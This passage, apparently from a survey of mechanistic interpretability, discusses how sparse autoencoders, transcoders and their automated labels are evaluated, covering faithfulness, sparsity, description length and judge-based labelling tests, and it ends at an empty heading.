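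A description can also preserve a network's behaviour better than it reconstructs the network's activations. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the scores of an SAE with 16,384 latents for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The SAE explains only 75% of the variance in the layer's activations, but replacing them with its reconstruction raises the model's loss from 2.94 to 3.05. Much of the unexplained variance apparently has little effect on predictions for ordinary text.

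Equal loss does not guarantee equal behaviour, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually followed. If a model gives 50% to the right token and 50% to one wrong token, a spliced version could give 50% to the right token and spread the rest over a thousand others without changing the loss. The loss can even improve, which also means that the description is not reproducing what the network does. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found such improvements at some layers of diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting one token after another.

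The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical. Requiring identical predictions may be stricter than an analyst needs, since some small differences in probability could be noise.

### Loss recovered and lost training compute

A rise of 0.11 nats is hard to judge by itself, so many papers report the fraction of loss recovered. They compare the damage from splicing with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero:

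loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original).

A score of 1 means that splicing in the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means that the reconstruction does no better than a list of zeros. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this formula.

The figures for Gemma 2 2B show how lenient this measure is. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. The third row is a hypothetical replacement that performs much worse than the SAE.

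| What the later layers receive | Loss in nats | Equally likely tokens | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original activation | 2.94 | 19 | 100% |
| The SAE's reconstruction | 3.05 | 21 | 98.8% |
| An invented, much worse stand-in | 4.00 | 55 | 88.8% |
| Zeros | 12.44 | about 250,000 | 0% |

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the model with a zeroed layer does about as well as picking tokens at random. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the earlier layers computed, so almost any sensible replacement looks good by comparison. The hypothetical replacement nearly triples the model's uncertainty and still recovers 89% of the loss.

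Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, proposed a more demanding scale, which measures how much compute it would take to train a comparable language model from scratch to the same loss as the spliced one. This measure is appealing because loss falls more and more slowly as training compute grows. Reducing loss from 5.0 nats to 4.5 takes little compute, while reducing it from 2.5 to 2.0 can take many times more and may involve most of what makes a model capable.

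Suppose, for illustration, that near Gemma's loss every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2 nats. Splicing in the SAE adds 0.11 nats, so the spliced model would have the same loss as a model trained with 10^(−0.11/0.2), or about 28%, of the original compute, even though the splice "recovers" 98.8% of the loss.

Gao and colleagues applied the measure to an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on a late layer of GPT-4. Splicing the SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the older measure.

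To calculate lost compute, researchers need to know how loss falls with compute for that family of models. This relationship is expensive to establish, and only a developer that has trained models of many sizes can do it easily. Lost compute also doesn't show which abilities the model has lost, and GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may not have the same abilities as a smaller model with the same loss.

Most of the more recent results are in other units. He et al. report changes in loss, and Delisle and Tan report how much less damage their SAEs do than ordinary ones. Without a scaling curve for each model, we can't tell from these figures whether newer SAEs do better than the 10% figure from 2024.

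### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error term, e = x − x̂, is the difference between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂. If it contained only noise, or rare features that a larger dictionary would eventually learn, it would be a minor problem for the SAE as a description of the network.

Gao and colleagues found signs that some reconstruction error would remain however large an SAE became. When they fitted curves to the error of increasingly large SAEs, the fit improved substantially if they allowed for this remaining error. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or in the extreme case unstructured noise.

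Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error terms of SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE's error can be computed exactly from the activation, but it was surprising how much of it a linear map could predict. Depending on the SAE, a linear map from the activation accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, and a linear probe for 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

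Engels and colleagues take the linear part as evidence that SAEs are mostly failing to learn some large linear subspaces. This part shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably includes features that the SAE has not yet learned. The nonlinear part, by contrast, stayed about the same size across a wide range of dictionary sizes in the middle layers they studied, when the number of active latents was fixed. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less accurately than one trained on the linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret.

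Both parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries alone won't remove the nonlinear part, and its makeup is still uncertain. Some of it may come from the SAE's encoder choosing the wrong latents or strengths, but a slower, more careful search for the right ones reduced the nonlinear error only slightly.

Gurnee found that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length, which suggested that the errors were unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, later work found that the gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. Models are more sensitive to changes in the directions their activations normally take, and SAE errors lie partly in those directions.

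### Following the same steps

Suppose a network receives four yes-or-no values, a, b, c and d. Its first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A lookup table with sixteen rows gives the right output for every possible input, but it fails as an account of the mechanism because nothing in it corresponds to the two intermediate results.

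In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its steps to match the network's internal process. Under their definition of explanatory faithfulness, an explanation must predict the intermediate activations at each layer, and it is faithful to the extent that these predictions are close to the real activations over some range of data.

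This definition rules out the lookup table. An SAE alone can't meet it either, because it describes what one layer contains but not how the network computed it. To describe the computation, researchers often use a transcoder, which the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* defines as a second network that takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a sparse dictionary of latents, but it replaces the layer's computation instead of re-expressing an activation.

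Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, found that a transcoder can use a different method from the network's within a single layer, even though matching each layer's output should leave little room for one. Two sorting programs that had to agree on memory contents after every operation, for example, would probably be the same program.

The original network in Olah's example computes the absolute value of each coordinate separately, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this method. When Olah made one input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that detected this input and produced the whole answer. The training penalty favours this shortcut because it uses one active latent, while the network's method needs three.

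A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Let the memorising latent have the strength

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2),

and let it add that amount to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first coordinate drops to 0.5, the original network returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the latent by itself gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The transcoder has tied together three coordinates that the network treats independently, and nobody would notice from the repeated input alone.

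Olah could largely remove the memorising latent by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the original layer does. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a transcoder for a real model should match these responses perfectly, since superposition probably blurs them. Still, two mechanisms can agree on all the activations in a dataset and differ on inputs just outside it, so a faithful account of the steps should also predict what happens when the steps change.

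### Replacement models

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to describe the steps of computation in whole language models. Each latent in these transcoders reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The resulting replacement model keeps the original attention layers but uses the transcoders' sparse latents in place of every MLP.

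Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents and chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They had kept only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out easy tokens, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. The test is also demanding because each layer of the replacement works on the slightly wrong results of earlier layers, so errors build up. Even so, a description that changes the top prediction on half the test prompts is a poor substitute for the model.

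For this reason, they studied individual prompts with a local replacement model, which adds back the error term at every layer and freezes the attention patterns at their values from the original run. Its output then matches the original model's exactly, but this is no evidence that the description is good. A description with no latents would match too, because its error terms would contain everything the MLPs produced.

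A better measure is how much of the output depends on the error terms. In the diagrams that Ameisen and colleagues draw of a model's steps, error terms affect later steps but have no causes shown, so an analyst tracing the answer backwards has to stop at them. In one example, they could trace 61% of the influence on the output back through latents to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% when they used an ordinary transcoder for each layer.

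The frozen attention patterns hide other steps. When a text that has mentioned "Aunt Sally" reaches the word "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The diagram shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Attention probably selected it because it had followed "Aunt", and this selection is the most interesting part of the mechanism.

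To test the mechanism more directly, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). Their squared difference was still about 40% of the size of the effect, and the mismatch grew over further layers. Interventions like these can also mislead, but here they show that a replacement can match the model's outputs exactly while matching its steps only roughly.

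Cross-layer transcoders also tend to skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that these transcoders could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, much like the lookup table for a, b, c and d. In a small model whose true mechanism was known, the shortcuts reproduced the model's behaviour but hid the intermediate results. A shorter path is easier to read, and Ameisen and colleagues consider it an advantage when the transcoder merges layers that repeat the same work. They also acknowledge that the transcoder may merge steps that are separate in the model.

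### Ordinary text and unusual inputs

All these scores are averages over a collection of text, so a description can score well even if it fails completely on rare inputs. Suppose an SAE for Gemma 2 2B were as bad as zeroing the layer on one token in 10,000 and perfect on the rest. The average loss would rise by less than 0.001 nats, compared with 0.11 for the real SAE.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, include part of this risk in a mathematical guarantee. They first run an SAE on a calibration sample and record which latents it uses. They then prove that

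R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη.

R(M) is the original model's average loss on new text, and R(h) is the loss of a spliced version that may use only the recorded latents. The term ε is the average change in loss caused by splicing in the full SAE. The last term covers new inputs that need an unrecorded latent, where η is the probability of such an input and Δ is the greatest possible difference in loss.

The bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B are "informative" only in the sense that they are better than guessing tokens uniformly at random, which is about as weak a baseline as zeroing out a layer. The proof also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test sample, so it doesn't cover prompts deliberately written to be strange.

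Ameisen and colleagues studied a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a program that steals passwords, with scrambled spelling and capital letters to disguise the request. The model refused. They tried to trace the refusal to the words that triggered it, but almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the latents showed that the model was refusing but not how it had recognised the request.

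## Sparsity and short descriptions

A description can be faithful and still useless, as are the network's raw numbers or a dictionary that activates thousands of latents for every token. Researchers therefore also want sparsity, meaning few active units on any one input. People can inspect only a few units at a time, and sparsity can single out one description among many that fit the activations equally well.

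### Fewer parts to read

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, about 65 of which are active on a given token. A person can feasibly read 65 labels, but not 25,000. Sparsity helps only if the reader can understand each part without the others, as Olah argued. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this requirement independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several latents together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations.

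A short list can still be unclear. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI systems, treats brevity as a common stand-in for interpretability, which only tests with people can measure. Some tests with people favour sparse codes. Klindt and colleagues describe experiments on word vectors in which people had to find the word that didn't belong in a list, such as "elephant" among numbers. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 57% with ordinary vectors to 71% with sparse ones. In another, precision rose from 46% to 92%, but the sparse method there also ruled out negative values, so sparsity may not account for the whole gain.

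### When a sparse description is unique

Two perpendicular features that never occur together illustrate the mathematical reason. The activations are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each needs only one axis. Axes rotated by 45 degrees describe the activations just as accurately, but every activation then needs both axes. Sparsity therefore favors the original axes, which *From Approximation to Emergence* describes as breaking the rotational symmetry between descriptions. This works only because the features are rarely active together. If both were always active, with independent, normally distributed strengths of equal spread, every rotation would look the same.

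Overlapping directions need a stronger condition to ensure that no two combinations of at most K directions give the same activation. The classical one is μ < 1/(2K − 1), where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions and K is the largest number in use at once. If two different combinations did give the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most 2K directions equal to zero. Let c be the coefficient largest in size, and consider the projection of the sum onto its direction. That direction contributes c, and each of the other directions, of which there are at most 2K − 1, contributes at most μ times the size of c. They can cancel c only if (2K − 1)μ is at least 1, which the condition rules out.

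The three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, with μ = 0.5, pass this test for K = 1 but fail it for K = 2. Since d₁ + d₂ = −d₃, an analyst who looks for the sparsest description when features 1 and 2 are active will wrongly choose −d₃.

Forbidding negative coefficients removes this ambiguity when at most two features are active. The three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and any point inside a wedge is a positive combination of the two directions along its edges and of no other pair. Each activation therefore has only one description with at most two features. Descriptions with three active features are still ambiguous because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so adding the same amount to all three strengths doesn't change the activation.

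The overlap condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a description that fails it may still be unambiguous. In *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions*, Zhao (2012) showed how to relax the condition for some dictionaries. A more precise test uses the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that can cancel one another out. *An Improved Lower Bound of The Spark With Application* (2012) gives the theorem that a combination using fewer than half that number is the sparsest possible. The triangle has a spark of 3, so again one active feature passes and two fail. The spark of a large dictionary is hard to compute, so overlap is the more practical measure.

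The overlap condition is very strict for real dictionaries. The GPT-2 activations, for example, have 768 dimensions, and a standard result called the Welch bound implies that among any 25,000 directions in that space, at least two overlap by 0.035 or more. The condition can then cover at most 14 active directions, but the SAE uses about 65, so no choice of 25,000 directions could meet the condition.

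Compressed sensing also offers a weaker guarantee, of recovery with high probability rather than in every case. Klindt and colleagues apply it to neural networks. If a network represents N features in M dimensions with at most K active at once, recovery is likely when M is larger than some constant times K ln(N/K). For the GPT-2 example, K ln(N/K) is about 387, roughly half of the 768 dimensions available. Whether 768 is enough depends on the constant, which the formula leaves unspecified. A constant of 2 would require about 774 dimensions, slightly more than GPT-2 has.

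### Assumptions that real activations may violate

Both guarantees require the analyst to know the directions already, whereas an SAE has to learn them. The theory also requires activations to be sums of a few directions, with little left over. The onion networks violate the rule that a direction's strength represents the intensity of its feature, and the persistent errors of large SAEs may come from parts of the activations that are not sparse sums.

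Curved features are another problem. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations by adding together a few known shapes, such as circles and spheres, then matched each shape to the unit that best predicted its presence. In a standard SAE, the matched units reconstructed only about 53% of the variance of their shapes, because the SAE had split each shape into several directions. Dictionaries whose units were small blocks of directions reconstructed 93% to 97%.

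Even if the true directions exist and an SAE learns them, its encoder may activate the wrong ones on a particular input. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that the usual simple encoder can't achieve the best recovery that compressed sensing allows. An ordinary SAE also assumes that a direction's strength is never negative. If a network uses positive values of a direction for praise and negative values for criticism, for example, the SAE needs two latents to represent it.

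The analyst has to choose how sparse the description should be. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, too little sparsity mixes features and too much discards information. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features.

### Few active units or a short description

A sparser description is not always a simpler one. Suppose every example has five attributes, such as colour, shape and size, and each attribute has ten equally common values, which gives 100,000 possible examples. One dictionary has 50 entries, one for each value of each attribute, and uses five of them to describe each example. Another has 100,000 entries, one for each complete combination, and uses only one per example. Both can reconstruct every example perfectly.

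The second dictionary has a lower L0, but most people would call the first one simpler. Description length, the number of bits needed to write a description down, helps explain why. Picking one of 100,000 equally likely examples takes log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Picking one of ten values five times takes the same number of bits, 5 × log₂ 10. But the dictionaries themselves are very different in size, and each entry takes 5,376 bits if it is a list of 768 numbers stored at 7 bits each.

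| | 50 entries | 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Active entries per example (L0) | 5 | 1 |
| Bits per example with a suitable code | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Bits per example when listing active entries by number | 28.2 | 16.6 |
| Bits for the whole dictionary | about 270,000 | about 540 million |

With a suitable code, the total description is shorter for the small dictionary. Spread over a million examples, the large dictionary adds about 538 bits per example and the small one 0.3. The gap shrinks with more data, to about 0.07 bits per example over 8 billion examples, which is as many activations as Bricken and colleagues used.

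The small dictionary reaches 16.6 bits per example only if its code uses the fact that every example has exactly one colour, one shape and so on. A cruder code that lists the active entries by number needs 5 × log₂ 50, or 28.2 bits. With that code, the large dictionary gives the shorter total once there are more than about 46 million examples. Unlike the large dictionary, the small one can still describe a combination that was not in the examples.

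In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of simplicity that can rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its length in bits, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They object that parsimony counts a simple entity and a very complicated one equally. L0 is a count of this kind, so it treats "red" and "large red striped metal cube" as one unit each.

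The usual SAE loss resembles a description length that leaves out the dictionary. The reconstruction error roughly measures what remains to be described, and the sparsity penalty roughly measures the length needed to describe the active latents. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) analyses a loss that adds a term for the dictionary, penalising every entry used at least once to represent the data.

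### Minimum description length

Minimum description length, or MDL, is the principle of choosing the shortest description that is accurate enough. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply it to SAEs by imagining that one person has to send activations to another. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then the active latents and their strengths for each activation. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, the cost of one activation is at most about

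L0 × (B + log₂ D).

For the GPT-2 SAE, with 7 bits per strength, this comes to about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text is the other extreme. Its L0 is 1, but naming the entry takes about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. They also acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because their SAE explains only 93% of the variance and the other two methods lose nothing.

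A fair comparison holds the error fixed. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsities to the same reconstruction error on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then rounded the strengths to about 5 bits each and calculated the description lengths. Small dictionaries with many active latents learned fragments of digits. Large, very sparse ones learned something close to whole digits copied from the data. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

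This is encouraging, because the calculation used no human ratings and still led to parts that a person might choose. But MNIST is far simpler than a language model's activations, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the strokes by eye. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the analyst has to train many SAEs before comparing them. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that the method could reduce needless feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature among several latents.

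Fel and colleagues have since applied MDL to DINOv3, a large image model. To decide how accurate a description must be, they degraded the activations step by step and tested whether simple probes could still use them. The probes classified images and outlined objects almost as well with 80% of the variance kept, but needed about 90% to judge depth. Fel and colleagues then added up the bits needed to name the active units, give their coordinates, correct the remaining error and store the dictionary.

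At these levels of accuracy, blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions. Much of the saving comes from having fewer active units to identify. For example, with 1,000 blocks of three directions each, identifying 10 active blocks takes about 78 bits, while identifying the same 30 directions individually takes about 239. When Fel and colleagues allowed blocks of up to 16 dimensions, the average block still used only about three. By this criterion, the best units for DINOv3 are small subspaces rather than single directions, though this may not hold for language models.

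### The choosing problem

Description length can also settle some cases that sparsity and reconstruction leave undecided. Take a dictionary with the directions

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.71, 0.71).

The activation (1, 1) can be written as d₁ + d₂ or, up to rounding, as 2d₁ + 1.41d₃. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation equally well and use two latents with positive strengths, so L0 is the same for both and can't be used to choose between them. If the latents have different labels, the analyst gets two different explanations of the same activation.

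An SAE's encoder will return one of the two descriptions, but that doesn't make it the right one, since another encoder for the same dictionary might return the other. An L1 penalty would favour the first, because its strengths sum to 2 and the second's sum to 3.41. But researchers originally used that penalty because L0 is hard to optimise, not because a smaller sum of strengths makes a better explanation. Many newer SAEs fix the number of active latents instead of using this penalty.

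An efficient code gives short codes to common strengths and long codes to rare ones. Suppose that when d₁ is active, its strength is 1 in half of cases and 2 in only one case in 64. Strength 1 then takes 1 bit to encode and strength 2 takes 6, so the first description is shorter unless the rest of the second saves at least 5 bits. This is a principled reason for the choice, but it is somewhat circular because the frequencies depend on how the analyst described all the other activations. The analyst therefore can't settle each case separately. Two descriptions can also still be exactly the same length.

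### Explanation as compression

MDL is based on the idea that to explain something is to compress it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this view from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. Someone who understands a series of observations can replace them with a shorter description and use it to reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For example, a long record of a pendulum's positions reduces to an equation and a starting point. Random noise contains no regularities, so nobody can compress or explain it in this way.

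One objection is that a short code may be unreadable. A zip file is shorter than the original document but harder to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this and reply that an explanation has to be the kind of compression that helps people understand. For SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues make this more specific by requiring independent additivity first and comparing lengths second. A zip file fails the first requirement because its bytes make no sense one at a time. This answers the objection, but it means description length can't be the only criterion. Even if two dictionaries satisfy independent additivity and have the same length, one might still be full of latents that nobody can name.

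A related objection is that the shortest description depends on the language. A language with a single word for "large red striped metal cube" can describe that combination briefly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains the standard reply. Some codes, called universal codes, need at most a fixed number of bits more than any other code, whatever the object. These extra bits hardly matter for a very large object. But there can be many of them, and an analyst choosing between two similar dictionaries may care about a smaller difference.

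A better reply is to accept that simplicity is relative and choose a language that suits the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and how they want to use the explanation. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, while a safety guarantee needs a more exact one. What is simple for a neural network may also not be simple for us. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) counts a hypothesis as simpler for a network if the network can express it with less precise weights. The Fourier method for modular addition may be simple in this sense. Its description is also short for readers who know Fourier transforms, but others have to learn them first.

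## Human interpretability

A description can be faithful and short and still mean nothing to the person reading it. Understanding is hard to measure directly, so researchers test how well a reader can use a written label for a unit to predict when the unit will fire, how strongly, and what it will change in the model's output. A dictionary may have millions of latents, so the reader is usually a second language model, called a judge, and a language model usually writes the labels too.

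A language model judge seems a reasonable substitute for a person on simple questions. *C²R* (2026) asked GPT-5-mini whether latents would fire on unseen texts. GPT-5-mini's answers matched those of human annotators 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74.

### Predicting when a unit fires

The most common test is detection. In the *SAEBench* (2025) version, a language model sees texts that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes a label. The judge then gets the label and 14 unmarked texts in random order, and decides which ones activate the latent. Ten of the texts are random, two activate the latent most strongly, and two come from the rest of its activation range, with stronger activations more likely to appear. The score is the share of texts the judge classifies correctly.

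A judge that always answered "no" would get about 10 out of 14 right, or 71%, because a random text rarely activates any given latent. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on active and inactive texts, so a judge that always answers "no" scores 50%.

Vague labels are a harder problem. Suppose a latent fires only on discussions of the offside rule in football, but its label is "sport". Few random texts are about sport, so the label still separates active texts from random ones well. If it classifies about 95% of each group correctly, its balanced accuracy is about 95%. But the typical latent in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Among 10,000 ordinary contexts, the label would therefore pick out the one active context and about 500 inactive ones.

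One remedy is to ask a model to generate new texts that fit the label, then check whether the latent fires on them. If the label is "sport" but the latent doesn't fire on a text about tennis, the label is too broad. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that detection tolerates labels that are slightly too broad, while generation tolerates labels that are slightly too narrow.

Fuzzing applies detection to individual tokens. The judge sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit the label. A label that names the right word but the wrong context can pass fuzzing and fail detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both.

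The way researchers build the test can also matter more than the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public library of latents. The inactive examples had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the active ones 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%. The language-model judges reached 83.8%, which is weak evidence that a label is good if a rule that ignores the label can score higher. The judges did not seem to be using the number of marks, and Chen did not find that published rankings of latents were wrong.

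### Predicting how strongly it fires

Simulation is a more demanding test, in which the judge uses the label to predict the unit's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. To save money, researchers usually test on a mix of random texts and the texts that activate the unit most.

Correlation gives most weight to the strongest activations. Suppose a latent has these activations on five tokens:

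0, 0, 8, 0, 2.

A label that explains only the strong activation might lead the judge to predict

0, 0, 10, 0, 0.

The correlation is 0.97, even though the label missed one of the two tokens on which the latent fired. If the weak activations mean something different from the strong ones, the score will barely reflect it.

Choosing which examples to use when writing a label creates a similar problem. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples were often specific and accurate for those examples but didn't cover the rest. Sampling from the whole range of strengths covered more cases but sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful.

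*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids labels. In its intruder test, a judge sees several texts that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the exception. The test measures whether the activating texts have something in common, but it doesn't produce a description of the latent.

### Predicting what it causes

Some units are easier to understand from their effects than from their inputs. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection.

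To score labels for output effects, they generate text twice from the same prompt, once normally and once while changing the latent's activation. A language model then estimates how probable the label is after reading each text. If z is the label, the score is the average of

ln p(z | changed text) − ln p(z | normal text).

For example, if the change raises the label's probability from 0.5% to 2%, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. Comparisons between units need to use the same size of change, because a large enough change can make a model repeat one word forever, an effect that is very easy to label. A good score doesn't show that the latent has this effect at its normal strength.

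A complete label should describe both what activates a latent and what the latent promotes. *From Input to Output* (2026) proposes a hypothesis for each, then has a judge rate the connection between the two hypotheses from 1 (no supported relation) to 5 (specific and strongly supported).

### What counts as one concept

All these tests check whether a label predicts a unit's behaviour. Researchers often also want the unit to be monosemantic, but a label can predict the behaviour of a polysemantic unit too. *FADE* (2025), a set of four measures for labels, allows a unit to respond to unrelated topics as long as the label lists them all. The label "cat faces or the fronts of cars" could therefore be an excellent description of a polysemantic neuron.

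Whether a unit is monosemantic depends on how finely the analyst divides the world into categories, as in Smith's example of dogs and breeds. Every latent is monosemantic if the only category is "things mentioned in text", but almost none are if each sentence has its own category. Zhang and Wang accept this and define monosemanticity only relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. Nobody has the full set for a language model, so they treat success at predicting activations as evidence of monosemanticity rather than a direct check.

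Even at a fixed level of detail, several concepts can fit the same observations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a state that becomes active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso. It could stand for Texas, for large cities in the southern United States, or for just those three places. New examples can separate these possibilities:

| Possible concept | Dallas, Houston, El Paso | Atlanta | Marfa, a small Texan town |
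|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | active | inactive | active |
| Large southern cities | active | active | inactive |
| These three cities | active | inactive | inactive |

All three labels would score the same on a test set without places like Atlanta and Marfa. Rare cases are especially easy to miss. Zhang and Wang describe a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample would probably contain neither, so it couldn't show that a label mentioning only Socrates was incomplete.

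### The illusion of a clear meaning

The same unit can also seem to have a different meaning in every dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model, where a neuron is one of the 768 coordinates of a sentence's activation. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels were about characters taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

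Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. An analyst who looked at only one of these datasets would probably have been confident about a neuron's meaning. Randomly chosen directions produced the same illusion of a clear meaning.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* uses geometry to explain, in part, why a direction can seem to represent different concepts in different datasets. The four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and sentences with similar activations tend to be about similar things. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to come from the same neighbourhood and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. In another dataset, the furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood and may share a different topic. Some directions did have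 a consistent relationship with particular words across datasets, so a direction can have a general meaning, but the top examples from one dataset aren't enough to establish it.

Automated scores have a similar weakness. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same SAE latents repeatedly with different datasets, samples, labelling models and wordings. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. With a new sample from the same dataset, the ten latents that scored best on detection or simulation overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. The average score changed much less, so a paper can report a stable average even when individual latents' scores are mostly noise.

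Some disagreement between datasets is legitimate, since a latent for computer code should rarely activate on Wikipedia text. But van der Ben and colleagues also found disagreement between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less convincing explanation.

### Why automated labels fail

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether low scores come from bad labels or from latents with no clear meaning. Three interpretability researchers used a tool built for the study to judge latents from an SAE with 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, the tool showed 20 activating texts from across its range of strengths, along with labels from three language models and the labels' scores. Each researcher judged between 138 and 168 latents or pairs of latents, and a classifier extended these judgments to the rest.

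The researchers classed 45% to 51% of the latents as well explained. Another 43% to 46% were "noisy", meaning the researchers could find no pattern in the texts that activated them. Only 5% to 9% had a pattern that the labels had missed, such as a shared word ending or topic. On these figures, better labelling would fix only a small share of the failures, and most of the rest would need a better SAE.

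In a few cases, the problem was visible only when two latents were compared. One fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", and another fired only on "state". Both had accurate labels, but the first latent's exception was arbitrary. Both would have passed a test that examined one latent at a time.

The percentages are uncertain because they rely heavily on the classifier. Kim and colleagues checked its judgments against a reference set that one of them had labelled with help from Claude. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.23 to 0.29, while the researchers' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65. But in the cases the researchers inspected themselves, noisy latents also outnumbered missed patterns by at least two to one, which supports the main finding.

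Automated scores alone did worse at spotting these latents. A baseline that used only score thresholds classified 58% of the noisy latents in the reference set as well-explained.

Some latents labelled "noisy" may still be interpretable. The researchers saw only the texts that activated each latent, so they might have labelled the reputation latent noisy even though its effect is easy to describe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such latents may need a category of their own. Some activating texts may also share a pattern that people don't recognise.

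### Do the concepts have to be human ones?

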